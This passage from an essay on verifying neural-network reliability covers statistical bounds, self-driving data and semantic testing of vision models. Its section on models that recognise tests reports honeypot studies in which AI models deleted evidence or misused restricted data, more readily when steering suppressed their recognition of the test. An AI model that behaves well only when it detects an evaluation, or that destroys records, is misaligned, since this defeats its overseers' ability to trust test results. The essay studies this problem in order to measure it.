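Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual sources of such a belief and found them weak. One is a good record with earlier products. If a developer's method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, or about 92%, provided the next product resembles the last ten. Another source is mathematical proof, but proofs about software can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings,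 which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

This argument allows a role for circuit analysis in principle, since knowledge of a mechanism could justify a stronger starting belief, but that knowledge must meet a high standard. Three decades later, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) was still working on the problem that expensive analyses supporting claims of extremely improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong. If an analysis has even a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, a regulator can learn little from its calculated failure rate of one in a billion.

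These arguments concern extreme targets and do not make measurement pointless elsewhere. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he argues, engineers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

### Driving to safety

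In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than theirs. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

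That is the most favourable case. If the fleet did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would take 11 billion miles. Safer cars are harder to assess because they produce fewer events to count.

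More common failures are much easier to measure. Driverless cars would have to travel 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that their injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show the same for crashes. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before release. RAND's summary of the problem, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), raises the possibility that nobody can gauge the cars' safety accurately until many of them are on public roads.

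Ten years later, Alphabet's self-driving company, Waymo, has nearly that much experience. Quartz (2026) reports that its robotaxis had driven over 220 million miles in five cities by March 2026. They were involved in 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. The total would have passed 275 million miles that summer at the rate Waymo has claimed, which is over 4 million miles a week.

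This is strong evidence about serious crashes on those routes. But the comparison combines serious injuries with deaths, which gives many more events to count than deaths alone would. The cars also drove only on city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, whereas Kalra and Paddock's benchmark covers every kind of American road. And most of the evidence became available only because the public was already sharing the road with the cars.

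### When conditions change

Every calculation above assumes that the tests resemble use. A small modification shows how much depends on this. Suppose a share *ε* of real inputs is of a kind that never appears in the tests. Clean tests limit the failure rate on the familiar inputs to about 3/*n*, but on the unfamiliar ones it could be anything up to 100%. The upper limit for real use is then

(1 − *ε*) × 3/*n* + *ε*.

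If 1% of real inputs are of a kind the tests don't cover, the failure rate could still be as high as just over 1% after a million tests without a failure. Running more tests of the same kind barely lowers that limit. If every test prompt for the coding assistant is dated 2023, *ε*, the share of real inputs the tests don't cover, reaches 100% the following year.

Sometimes a network meets the same conditions in use as in testing, but in different proportions. For example, a pedestrian detector might miss 1% of pedestrians by day and 6% at night. If 10% of the tests are at night, the measured miss rate is 1.5%. A delivery company that does half its driving at night would see 3.5%. A tester who has kept separate counts for day and night can recalculate the rate for the company, which is one reason for using semantic tests. The correction works only for conditions that the tester thought to record.

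Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's measured reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. An operating system that is reliable at one site can be unreliable at another. Mechanical engineers can often test a part under heavier loads than it will meet in use and conclude that it will survive lighter ones. Software has no general equivalent, because its failures come from specific combinations of events rather than an excess of one identifiable stress.

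A change inside the system can also make old tests irrelevant. Shaw gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that validated its software and then, months later, in July 2024, sent out a new configuration file, which it treated as mere data. A flaw in the file caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. Retraining a neural network is a far larger change than a new configuration file because it can alter all the weights at once. A developer who retrains a network to fix one fault therefore can't assume that the tests the previous version passed still apply.

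New surroundings therefore call for new evidence. When Waymo expanded to Atlanta, it analysed the results there separately. Waymo reports that in more than 5.4 million miles its cars had 86% fewer crashes involving injury than its human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. The same mileage provides much less evidence about crashes causing serious or fatal injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 of these over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of having none.

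### Models that recognise tests

A language model can behave differently if something in the prompt indicates a test. For example, the scenario may be too dramatic, the names may sound invented, or the files may contain only what the story needs. If the model behaves better when it detects such cues, the test results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises the problem in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*. An ordinary policy chooses an action *a* from an input *x*. A conditional policy also depends on a hidden variable *r*, which is either "evaluation" or "deployment". The evaluator sees only the inputs and actions that occur during evaluation, so a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when *r* is "evaluation" produce the same record. Santos-Grueiro concludes that no finite amount of behavioural evidence can distinguish the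 two as long as the interaction reveals which situation the model is in.

That conclusion is strictly true only if the model recognises every test. If it mistakes a share *m* of the tests for real use, and behaves on those as it would in use, then only about *nm* of *n* tests are informative, and the zero-failure limit becomes roughly 3/(*nm*). If the model recognises 90% of 1,000 tests, a clean run limits the failure rate to 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises all of them, a clean run sets no limit. The 3% limit also holds only if the unrecognised tests are typical, and they may well be the least tempting ones.

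### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in 2025, contains the most detailed public investigation of this problem in a commercial model. One test set contains 100 artificial "honeypot" scenarios that give the model a chance to act unethically in its own interest. In one, the model plays a company assistant that has been sharing confidential techniques with students. It learns from company emails that a compliance scan may expose this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

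An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions (here, unethical ones such as deleting the evidence) on about 11% of the prompts, while Sonnet 4.5 took none. But on more than 80% of the prompts, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the situation looked like a test. That leaves at most 20 or so prompts on which it might have believed the scenario was real. Zero failures on 20 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, so this result alone could not show that Sonnet 4.5 was better than Sonnet 4.

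Anthropic's researchers first looked for signs that the model recognised tests even when it didn't mention them. They exaggerated the difference between the two models by calculating new logits:

exaggerated = Sonnet 4.5 + *α* × (Sonnet 4.5 − Sonnet 4).

With *α* = 1, the exaggerated model mentioned testing more often and earlier in its answers. In one scenario, it identified the test even though Sonnet 4.5 had not. The researchers took this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes internally represents the possibility of a test without mentioning it.

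They then collected 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four of those had grown more active on misalignment tests during training. The other four directions came from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as having a conversation with a user. They subtracted the activations on the last token of the second prompt from those of the first to get a "testing" direction.

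The researchers steered the model away from each direction in turn, at every token. They chose the steering strength by trial and error, to change behaviour without making the text incoherent, and excluded garbled answers. Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. With some directions, the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8–9% of prompts. With most of the others, it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero.

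As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features at the same strength. These reduced mentions of testing less than the other features did and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model's activations does not by itself explain the misbehaviour. In the file-deletion scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had originally refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from the "testing" direction, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Unstated recognition of the test may therefore have contributed to the original refusal.

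The effect of steering varied between test sets. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 identified the test every time and never misbehaved on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research. Steering raised its rate of misaligned actions to a few per cent (one or a few cases), compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a set about financial crimes, the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and steering produced no misaligned actions. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, steering along some directions made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions. With one feature suppressed, it trained a system on user data marked "do not use", even though it had noted that this broke the rules.

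An earlier snapshot from Sonnet 4.5's training reacted more strongly to the steering, and its rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots was sometimes higher than Sonnet 4's. Anthropic infers that recognising tests accounted for part of the improvement between the snapshot and the final model, but not all of it.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a simpler and better-known version, in which measured misalignment dropped to 0% and steering revealed a true rate of "roughly 8%". That figure matches the system card's maximum, but it comes from the most effective of 14 steering directions on one of several test sets. It measures a steered model in contrived scenarios, so it does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Google DeepMind's researchers also write that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic points out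 that the results can be explained without such a strategy, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

Outside commentators disagreed about how much of the improvement to discount. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment*, accepted that awareness had some effect but doubted that it was the main explanation. The model had also improved on tests that it could not have distinguished from real requests.

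The remedy used the model's internals, but the researchers did not trace the circuit through which cues in a prompt lead to a refusal. Anthropic states that it does not yet understand the mechanism and leaves circuit-finding methods to future work. Google DeepMind's researchers cite the case as evidence that partial understanding can be enough to solve a practical problem. They add that sparse autoencoders, despite years of research, did no better than a direction derived from a single pair of prompts.

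Because Anthropic did not know the mechanism, it could not rule out that its steering directions represented ethical behaviour as well as recognition of tests. If they did, the steering would have weakened the model's ethics directly. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct and the features do not seem to encode it. Tracing the circuit might settle the question.

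In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often identified them as tests. All the prompts were variants of three core stories, so Anthropic suspected that the model recognised the rest as well.

In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did. Its internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but considers the trend worth watching. If those effects grow, *m* in the formula above will approach zero, and clean test results will provide almost no evidence about how the model behaves in real usage.

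### How testers reply

Testers regard most of these problems as reasons to test better. The obvious improvement is to make tests more realistic, with consistent company records, unremarkable names, and tools that respond as real ones would. Anthropic describes developing realistic tests for high-stakes misbehaviour as a central but solvable problem. It also argues that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough, and that evaluators need to see it act normally in realistic settings. Google DeepMind's researchers are less hopeful, and expect sufficiently realistic data to be very difficult to construct in the long run. A scenario that one model treats as real may not work on the next, so testers have to check again with each new model.

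Another option is to make the model worse at recognising tests. Santos-Grueiro trained two openly available models so that simple classifiers could no longer easily read evaluation cues from a chosen part of their activations. This reduced the conditional misbehaviour in three controlled experiments without measurably harming the models' usefulness. In the experiment with a planted trigger for insecure code, however, the misbehaviour fell even though the cue could still be read from the activations. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that the method eliminates such behaviour. A model altered in this way may also differ from the one the developer meant to release.

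Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling typical inputs. In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people or other models vary the prompts and pursue those that bring the system closest to misbehaving. This can reveal a fault in an afternoon that random requests would trigger once in a million tries, and one confirmed failure disproves a claim that the system never fails. But an unsuccessful search gives no 3/*n* limit, because the inputs are not drawn from real use. Its value depends on how good the searcher is, which researchers try to measure in trials with planted faults. Searching harder does not solve the recognition problem either, since the system may recognise stranger prompts as tests more easily.

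A developer can test a new model on a random sample of the requests that customers sent to the current one, with their permission. These prompts are realistic, with no invented names or contrived plots, and each kind of request appears about as often as it does in real use, so the zero-failure bound applies as long as customers' habits do not change.

Testers can replay saved conversations with a new model, but ordinary traffic rarely gives a model a real chance to do serious damage. If one conversation in 100,000 does, a million saved conversations would contain about ten such chances. A new model that behaves well in all ten could still misbehave in up to 26% of such chances, at 95% confidence. Some researchers therefore try to estimate the rates of rare failures from a model's internals instead of waiting for failures to appear. Replaying is also hard when the model uses tools. Once the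 new model takes a different step from the old one, the saved record no longer shows what would have happened next, so the tester has to simulate it.

Finally, developers can keep measuring after release, under real conditions. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, with regulations that change as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini's formula can help developers decide how cautious a pilot should be. If the only evidence is 1,000 hours of operation without a failure, doubling the total exposure carries a 50% risk of a first failure, and expanding it a hundredfold carries a 99% risk.

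Large-scale monitoring of conversations is already feasible. Anthropic used an automated tool to screen 250,000 real conversations from early testing of Sonnet 4.5 for apparent happiness or distress in the model, and found apparent distress in 0.48% of them. Developers could screen for misconduct in a similar way, though they would count only what the tool detected. Monitoring works much better for frequent, visible and reversible failures than for others. A car that brakes needlessly produces a record the same day, but a vulnerability in generated code may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it. By then, customers may have copied the code into thousands of other programs.

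## What do semantic tests add for vision models?

A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers, but its requirements concern things like pedestrians, rain and darkness. To test how well a detector works in rain, a tester therefore has to choose, alter or create images according to what they show.

Such tests can reveal failures that an average hides. Suppose that 95% of the pedestrians in a detector's test images are on the verge and 5% are in the road, and that the detector finds 98% of those on the verge but only 40% of those in the road. Overall it finds

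0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%.

Its miss rate of 4.9% satisfies SMIRK's 7% limit, yet it misses three in five of the people standing in front of the car.

### Shortcut learning

A network can acquire this kind of weakness through shortcut learning, in which it comes to rely on something that merely accompanied the right answer in the training images. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans was reacting to his questioners' small, unintended movements. He failed when they did not know the answer, but tests in which they did know it could not reveal this.

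Dreyer and colleagues found shortcuts in a network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. Dermatologists look for signs such as asymmetry, a ragged border and a blue-white veil. The network had learned some valid signs, but plasters and reddened skin also counted strongly against melanoma, and rulers counted slightly in favour of it. Test images from the same collection also contain plasters and rulers, so the shortcuts work on them too.

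The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they removed 40 neurons that they had linked to irrelevant features, out of 512 in the network's penultimate layer. In the other, they retrained the network on images with artefacts pasted in at random. Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on images without artefacts (for melanoma, from 71.4% to 72.8%), so both seemed adequate by that measure. But when the researchers added a reddish tint to the test images, the network with neurons removed still lost over 20% of its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts.

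### Ways of testing by meaning

The simplest semantic test counts errors separately for each condition, or slice, such as night or a partly hidden pedestrian. Each slice needs enough images of its own. By the zero-failure bound, the detector must find 42 night-time pedestrians without a miss to support a 7% limit on its miss rate at night, however many it has found by day. The tester may have only a handful of images of rare conditions, which are often the dangerous ones.

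A tester can get more tests from each image by transforming it in a way that should not change the answer. If a detector finds a pedestrian in a photograph, it should still find her after the tester mirrors or slightly darkens the photograph. The tester only compares the two outputs, so nobody has to know the right answer. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) compared several ways to guide an automatic search for test images when the right answers are unknown. Consistency under transformation worked best, leading the search to the images on which the networks did worst. But a detector that misses the same pedestrian in both versions still passes the test. A transformation can also change the right answer, for example by adding fog thick enough to hide the pedestrian.

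Other testers create images with 3D rendering or a diffusion model (a network that can generate images from text descriptions), which lets them vary one property at a time. If only the clothing differs between two images, a change in the output must come from the clothing. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, rendered car interiors to test systems that report, for example, whether the driver is holding a phone or whether there is a baby on board. They described each scene by 19 features, including the driver's height, the lighting and the position of any luggage. An algorithm started from random scenes, kept those that caused the most errors or differed most from earlier ones, and altered and recombined their features to make the next batch.

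In the cheaper of two BMW prototypes, 62% of the scenes from this search caused at least one error, compared with 30% of random scenes. The algorithm selects for failures, so the 62% is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

A tester can also start from a requirement in ordinary words and generate images to match it. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, use requirements of the form "if A, then the network shall do B". One of them, based on Virginia's driving code, forbids a driving network to accelerate when a vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. Their method has four steps:

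1. Label the training images with the terms used in the requirements, such as "in the same lane".
2. Fine-tune a diffusion model on the images that satisfy condition A.
3. Generate new images that should satisfy A.
4. Run the network on them and check whether it does B.

The requirement determines the right answer, so nobody has to label the new images. Classifiers trained to check the generated images classified 91.9% of them as satisfying A, across 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving. The tests produced violations of 17 requirements.

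Some of these violations were due to a flaw in the specification rather than a fault in the network. One requirement was that the driving network slow down if a red or yellow light controlled its lane. The network often failed to, but in the failing images the light was far away. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add a distance to the requirement.

In another case the images were wrong. The requirement applied only when no vehicle was within ten metres, but all 30 of the failing images the researchers inspected showed a vehicle closer than that. The paper reports false alarm rates below 11.5% throughout, but calculates them as a share of all tests run rather than of failed tests. For this requirement the rate was 11.3%, although every inspected failure was a false alarm.

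### A worked example of coverage

Conditions also occur in combination. A tester of the pedestrian detector might choose five properties with four values each:

| Property | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Day | Dusk | Night, lit street | Night, unlit road |
| Weather | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
| Clothing | Pale | Dark | Reflective | Patterned |
| Hidden part | None | Legs | Upper body | One side |
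| Person | Walking adult | Child | Wheelchair user | Adult pushing a bicycle |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. With 42 images for each, the tester would need 43,008 images.

Pairwise testing is a cheaper goal. It requires every pair of values from different properties to appear together in at least one test. There are 10 ways to choose two properties and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 160 pairs. One test covers 10 of them, so the tester needs at least 16 tests, and 16 are enough. In the following list, each five-digit number is one test and gives the values of the five properties in the order of the table:

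11111, 12234, 13342, 14423,
21222, 22143, 23431, 24314,
31333, 32412, 33124, 34241,
41444, 42321, 43213, 44132.

Test 12234 shows an adult in dark clothing pushing a bicycle through daytime rain, with their upper body hidden. Across the tests, each of the 16 possible pairs of digits appears exactly once in any two positions.

These 16 tests include every pair of values that could cause a failure together, but only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three, so they can miss a failure that requires three values together. For example, rain on an unlit road occurs only in test 42321, where the pedestrian wears reflective clothing. A detector whose only fault is missing people in dark clothing on unlit roads in the rain would therefore pass all 16 tests.

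Coverage also doesn't measure how often a model fails. A detector that fails 95% of the time under some combination of conditions still has a 5% chance of passing a single test under those conditions. Pairwise coverage is therefore most useful for finding gaps in a test set, such as missing images of wheelchair users in fog.

### REACT and SemaLens

Measuring coverage requires knowing what each image shows, and labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes instead using a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. One part of the proposal, REACT, turns written requirements into test cases. The other, SemaLens, tests and examines a perception model.

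Their example is an experimental rover that must keep moving along a designated path until it reaches a traffic cone. REACT would process this requirement as follows:

1. A language model rewrites it in restricted English, a version of the language with fixed grammar and only one reading per sentence. If the original is ambiguous, the model offers several versions.
2. The tool shows the engineer scenarios in which the versions lead to different verdicts. The engineer accepts or rejects each scenario until one version is left.
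3. Software translates that version into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, next or eventually.
4. An automated analysis looks for conflicts with the other requirements.
5. The tool generates test cases, each with a link to the requirement it tests.

Step 2 addresses the kind of misunderstanding behind Shaw's reactor accident. A scenario with a fault just after the valve had opened would have shown the engineers and programmers that they disagreed.

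SemaLens relies on CLIP, a vision-language model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. The embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them measures how well the two match. To monitor the rover, SemaLens uses CLIP to compare each camera image with captions for being on the path and for encountering the cone. It counts a condition as true if the similarity exceeds 0.4, then uses the temporal-logic formula to check whether the sequence of images meets the requirement. SemaLens would measure coverage in much the same way, counting an image as covering "rain" if its similarity to that concept passes a chosen threshold. Another module would build on Mozumder and colleagues' method to generate test images.

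These uses of SemaLens need only the images, but its debugging module also uses the perception model's activations. It learns a mapping from those activations to CLIP's embeddings and checks which concepts the mapped activations resemble. If the model classifies an image as a truck, the mapped activations should be closer to "metallic" than to "ears".

Mavridou and colleagues call their work a research idea paper and report no evaluation of the combined system. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) had tested the debugging module earlier, with mixed results, in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. They examined a network that sorts images into ten classes, such as truck and frog. It had misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images, and they wanted to know whether each error arose in the encoder, which extracts features from the image, or in the head, the final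 layer that chooses a class.

The researchers tested the method by randomising a few of the network's neurons. The method attributed 91% of the resulting errors to the encoder when these neurons were spread throughout the encoder, and 98% to the head when they were in the head. But when they were all in one block of the encoder, the method wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head.

The method also depends on CLIP's accuracy, which was lower on the images that mattered. In this trial, CLIP misclassified about 1.2% of the whole test set but 11% (18 of 163) of the images that the network had got wrong. Testers who use CLIP this way should therefore have people check a sample of its outputs, particularly for suspected failures. Mozumder and colleagues had several people inspect 300 failing images, and the assessors disagreed on only 1.7% of them about whether condition A held.

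Hu and colleagues also tried to use the concepts to catch misclassifications while the network was running. Their introduction reports a detection accuracy of about 80%, but their results table shows only 16.3% of misclassifications caught in total. The rates for individual classes in that table are all 50% or higher, so the total cannot be their average. A safety case should not rely on either figure until someone has reconciled them.

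### SemanticLens

Despite the similar name, SemanticLens is a separate system, the one with which Dreyer and colleagues look inside a network and place its neurons among searchable concepts. It uses CLIP's embedding space for this:

1. For each neuron, find the images that activate it most strongly, about 30 of them, and crop each one to the part responsible.
2. Convert these patches into CLIP embeddings and average them. If *F*(*x*) is the embedding of patch *x*, neuron *k* receives the position *θₖ* = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*xᵢ*).
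3. Calculate how much each neuron contributes to individual predictions.

An evaluator can then type "palm tree" and retrieve the neurons whose positions are most similar to that phrase's embedding. For an audit, the evaluator lists the concepts the network should use for a class and, separately, those it should not. Each neuron gets one score per list, equal to its highest similarity to any concept on that list. A neuron that contributes heavily to the decision but matches only the unwanted concepts is a warning sign.

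Dreyer and colleagues audited how a widely used image classifier recognises an ox. Some important neurons matched valid concepts, such as curved horns. Others matched concepts that often appear with oxen in the training photographs, namely palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers used these findings to design a behavioural test that measured the effect, using generated images that showed these concepts without an ox. When the generated images contained only one of the three, the network's score for "ox" separated them from images of real oxen almost perfectly (an AUROC above 98%). When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUROC fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of the images.

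The researchers also audited 26 other classes and found that irrelevant or background features contributed in every one, such as snow for "shovel". Whether such a feature is a fault can depend on the model's stated use. Snow is a reasonable clue to a shovel, but it becomes a problem if that use includes shovels in summer.

Any semantic test can fail if its list of concepts leaves out something important. SemanticLens partly addresses this by showing which important neurons match nothing on the list, so that a person can inspect them. Dreyer and colleagues discovered this way that the classifier used palm trees and watermarks. A behavioural test gives no such hint, because it doesn't cover properties that nobody listed.

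But the answer depends on neurons having a single, recognisable meaning. Dreyer and colleagues found that VGG-16, an older network, contained neurons that responded to several unrelated things and matched the expected concepts poorly. Vision transformers also tended to be harder to interpret. The researchers found no neuron for Angus or Hereford cattle and took this as a gap in the classifier's knowledge. Because of superposition, however, a network can represent a breed across several neurons, so the lack of a dedicated neuron does not prove that the knowledge is missing. The researchers note that SemanticLens can also search the features of a sparse autoencoder, which may reduce this problem.

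CLIP also has to suit the subject, so for the melanoma network the researchers used a version trained on skin lesions. Even with a suitable version, a label summarises only the images that activate a neuron most. In a study with over 200 participants, the system's scores for how clear or mixed a neuron's images looked correlated well with human judgement (above 0.74). This is evidence that the scores reflect how people see those images, but it doesn't show what the neuron does on other inputs.

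### Do failures on artificial images carry over to real ones?

A network can fail on a generated image simply because the image is strange. In an extreme case from *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), a generator called SinVAD scored 100% for exposing faults, but it produced invalid images, some entirely black. In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), an object detector failed on 6.58% of generated driving scenes. Some scenes contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects, but the images that caused failures were not measurably less realistic than the rest. *DILLEMA* (2025) reports that people still recognised the correct label in the vast majority of its generated images. This suggests that many of the failures were genuine, though the paper acknowledges that some may come from synthetic artefacts.

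Comparisons with real images are more informative. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. They compared how well each network performed on artificially degraded images and on photographs taken in bad weather and at night. A correlation of 1 between the two scores would mean that results on the artificial images perfectly predicted the differences between networks on the real ones.

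| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition. For a claim about driving in fog or at night, the exceptions matter more than the average. Performance in artificial fog explained only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog (a correlation of 0.35), and artificial frost was a better guide. Even a high correlation only helps to choose between networks. The correlation for snow was 0.87, and it could be that high even if every network did far worse in real snow than in artificial snow.

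Sorokin and Friedl checked their rendered scenes more directly by rebuilding 53 of them in a real car, with real objects and a doll for the baby. For 89% of the features, the cheaper BMW prototype was either right in both versions or wrong in both. Much of this agreement is to be expected from a system that is usually right. If it got 90% of features right in each version and its errors were unrelated, the agreement would still be 82%. The mismatches were concentrated in a few cases, such as luggage partly hidden by the front seats and a black seat belt against a black shirt.

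The researchers transferred the style of a real scene onto the rendered images to make them look more like photographs, which raised agreement by 2.6%. General-purpose image generators worked poorly in preliminary experiments because they moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera angle, so the recorded correct answer may no longer fit the picture.

Neither study counted the failures of a system in service, so the link from semantic tests to failures in use remains indirect. Rebuilding scenes is at least practical, since the 53 in-car scenes took up to six hours. A tester whose detector fails in rendered night scenes could restage a sample of them on a closed road with a dummy, and find out which failures also occur there before anyone retrains the network.

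## How much of a vision model do its circuits explain?

Circuit analysis began with image classifiers. Around 2020, a team at OpenAI reported thousands of hours of work on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. It has only 6.8 million weights and is one of the most closely studied vision models, so it gives a fair idea of how much circuit analysis could help someone who has to vouch for the safety of a pedestrian detector.

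InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means each of its neurons applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A neuron that detects wheels can therefore detect them anywhere. Neurons in early layers respond to simple features, such as edges, in small patches of the image. Neurons in later layers combine these features to detect larger shapes and objects.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

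Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims, which they called speculative:

1. **Features** are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in the activations, often to single neurons, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. **Circuits** are features connected by weights, and people can understand these too.
3. **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different models trained for different tasks.

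A certifier can explain a single detector only if the first two claims are true. The third affects the amount of work, because if it is false, analysts have to start again with every new network. It also has the weakest support, which Olah and colleagues describe as anecdotal. They had seen two kinds of simple feature recur in several network designs, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Both kinds occur in the early layers, so their recurrence is weak evidence that different pedestrian detectors recognise heads and legs in the same way.

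### Feature visualisation

An analyst who wants to know what a neuron detects can look at the photographs that activate it most. But photographs contain many things at once, so a neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might be detecting heads, snouts or fur. *Feature Visualization* (2017) popularised the alternative of generating an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible.

The procedure starts from random noise. Let *a*(*x*) be the neuron's activation on image *x*. The computer calculates how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, and changes all the pixels accordingly:

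*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. It then repeats this many times. Imagine a neuron that sees two pixels and subtracts the right one from the left. Each step brightens the left pixel and darkens the right one, and the result is a sharp edge, which is what the neuron detects.

With real neurons, this plain version produces noisy images, so researchers randomly shift and rotate the image between steps and add penalties that favour smoother or more varied results. These adjustments make the images easier to read, but some of what a viewer sees comes from the researchers' choices.

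### Ten neurons that detect curves

The layer called 3b contains ten neurons that seem to detect curved lines, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for this interpretation. Four concern the neurons' responses to images:

- Feature visualisation produces curves.
- The photographs that activate the neurons most contain curves.
- Drawings of curves activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
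- If the analyst gradually rotates a photograph, one neuron falls silent as the neuron for the next orientation becomes active.

The other three pieces of evidence concern the weights. Later neurons use the curve detectors' outputs to recognise circles and spirals, as one would expect, and a copy of the detectors with weights chosen by hand behaves similarly. The weights leading into the detectors also make sense. A five-by-five grid of weights connects a simple curve detector in an earlier layer to a 3b detector of the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The 3b neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve that run in the right direction at each point along an arc, and pieces running the opposite way reduce its activation.

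*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one of the ten neurons in detail. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. When the neuron was strongly active, the image reliably contained a curve. However, the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and strong activations are rare.

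To allow for this, the researchers weighted each activation by its strength. If a neuron has 90 activations of strength 1 and 10 of strength 9, for example, the 10 strong ones contribute half of its total activation (90 of 180 units). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the curve detector's activation.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. Cammarata had begun to see after-images of curves, and when the team visualised what had activated the neuron, they found faint curves that he had missed. This explanation is plausible, but the people who proposed the hypothesis came up with it after seeing the result, so a certifier would want a second person to label new images.

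A neuron can be an unreliable detector even when we know what it detects. Some drawn curves activated curve-detecting neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average, but barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. In a pedestrian detector, this sensitivity could matter more than knowing what the neuron detects.

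### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The team also tested its account of how edges become lines, and lines become curves, by trying to reproduce the mechanism. Olah wrote a small program that used this account to fill in the weights of an empty network. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes the result as hundreds of neurons over five layers. It has about 50,000 weights, none of them set by training.

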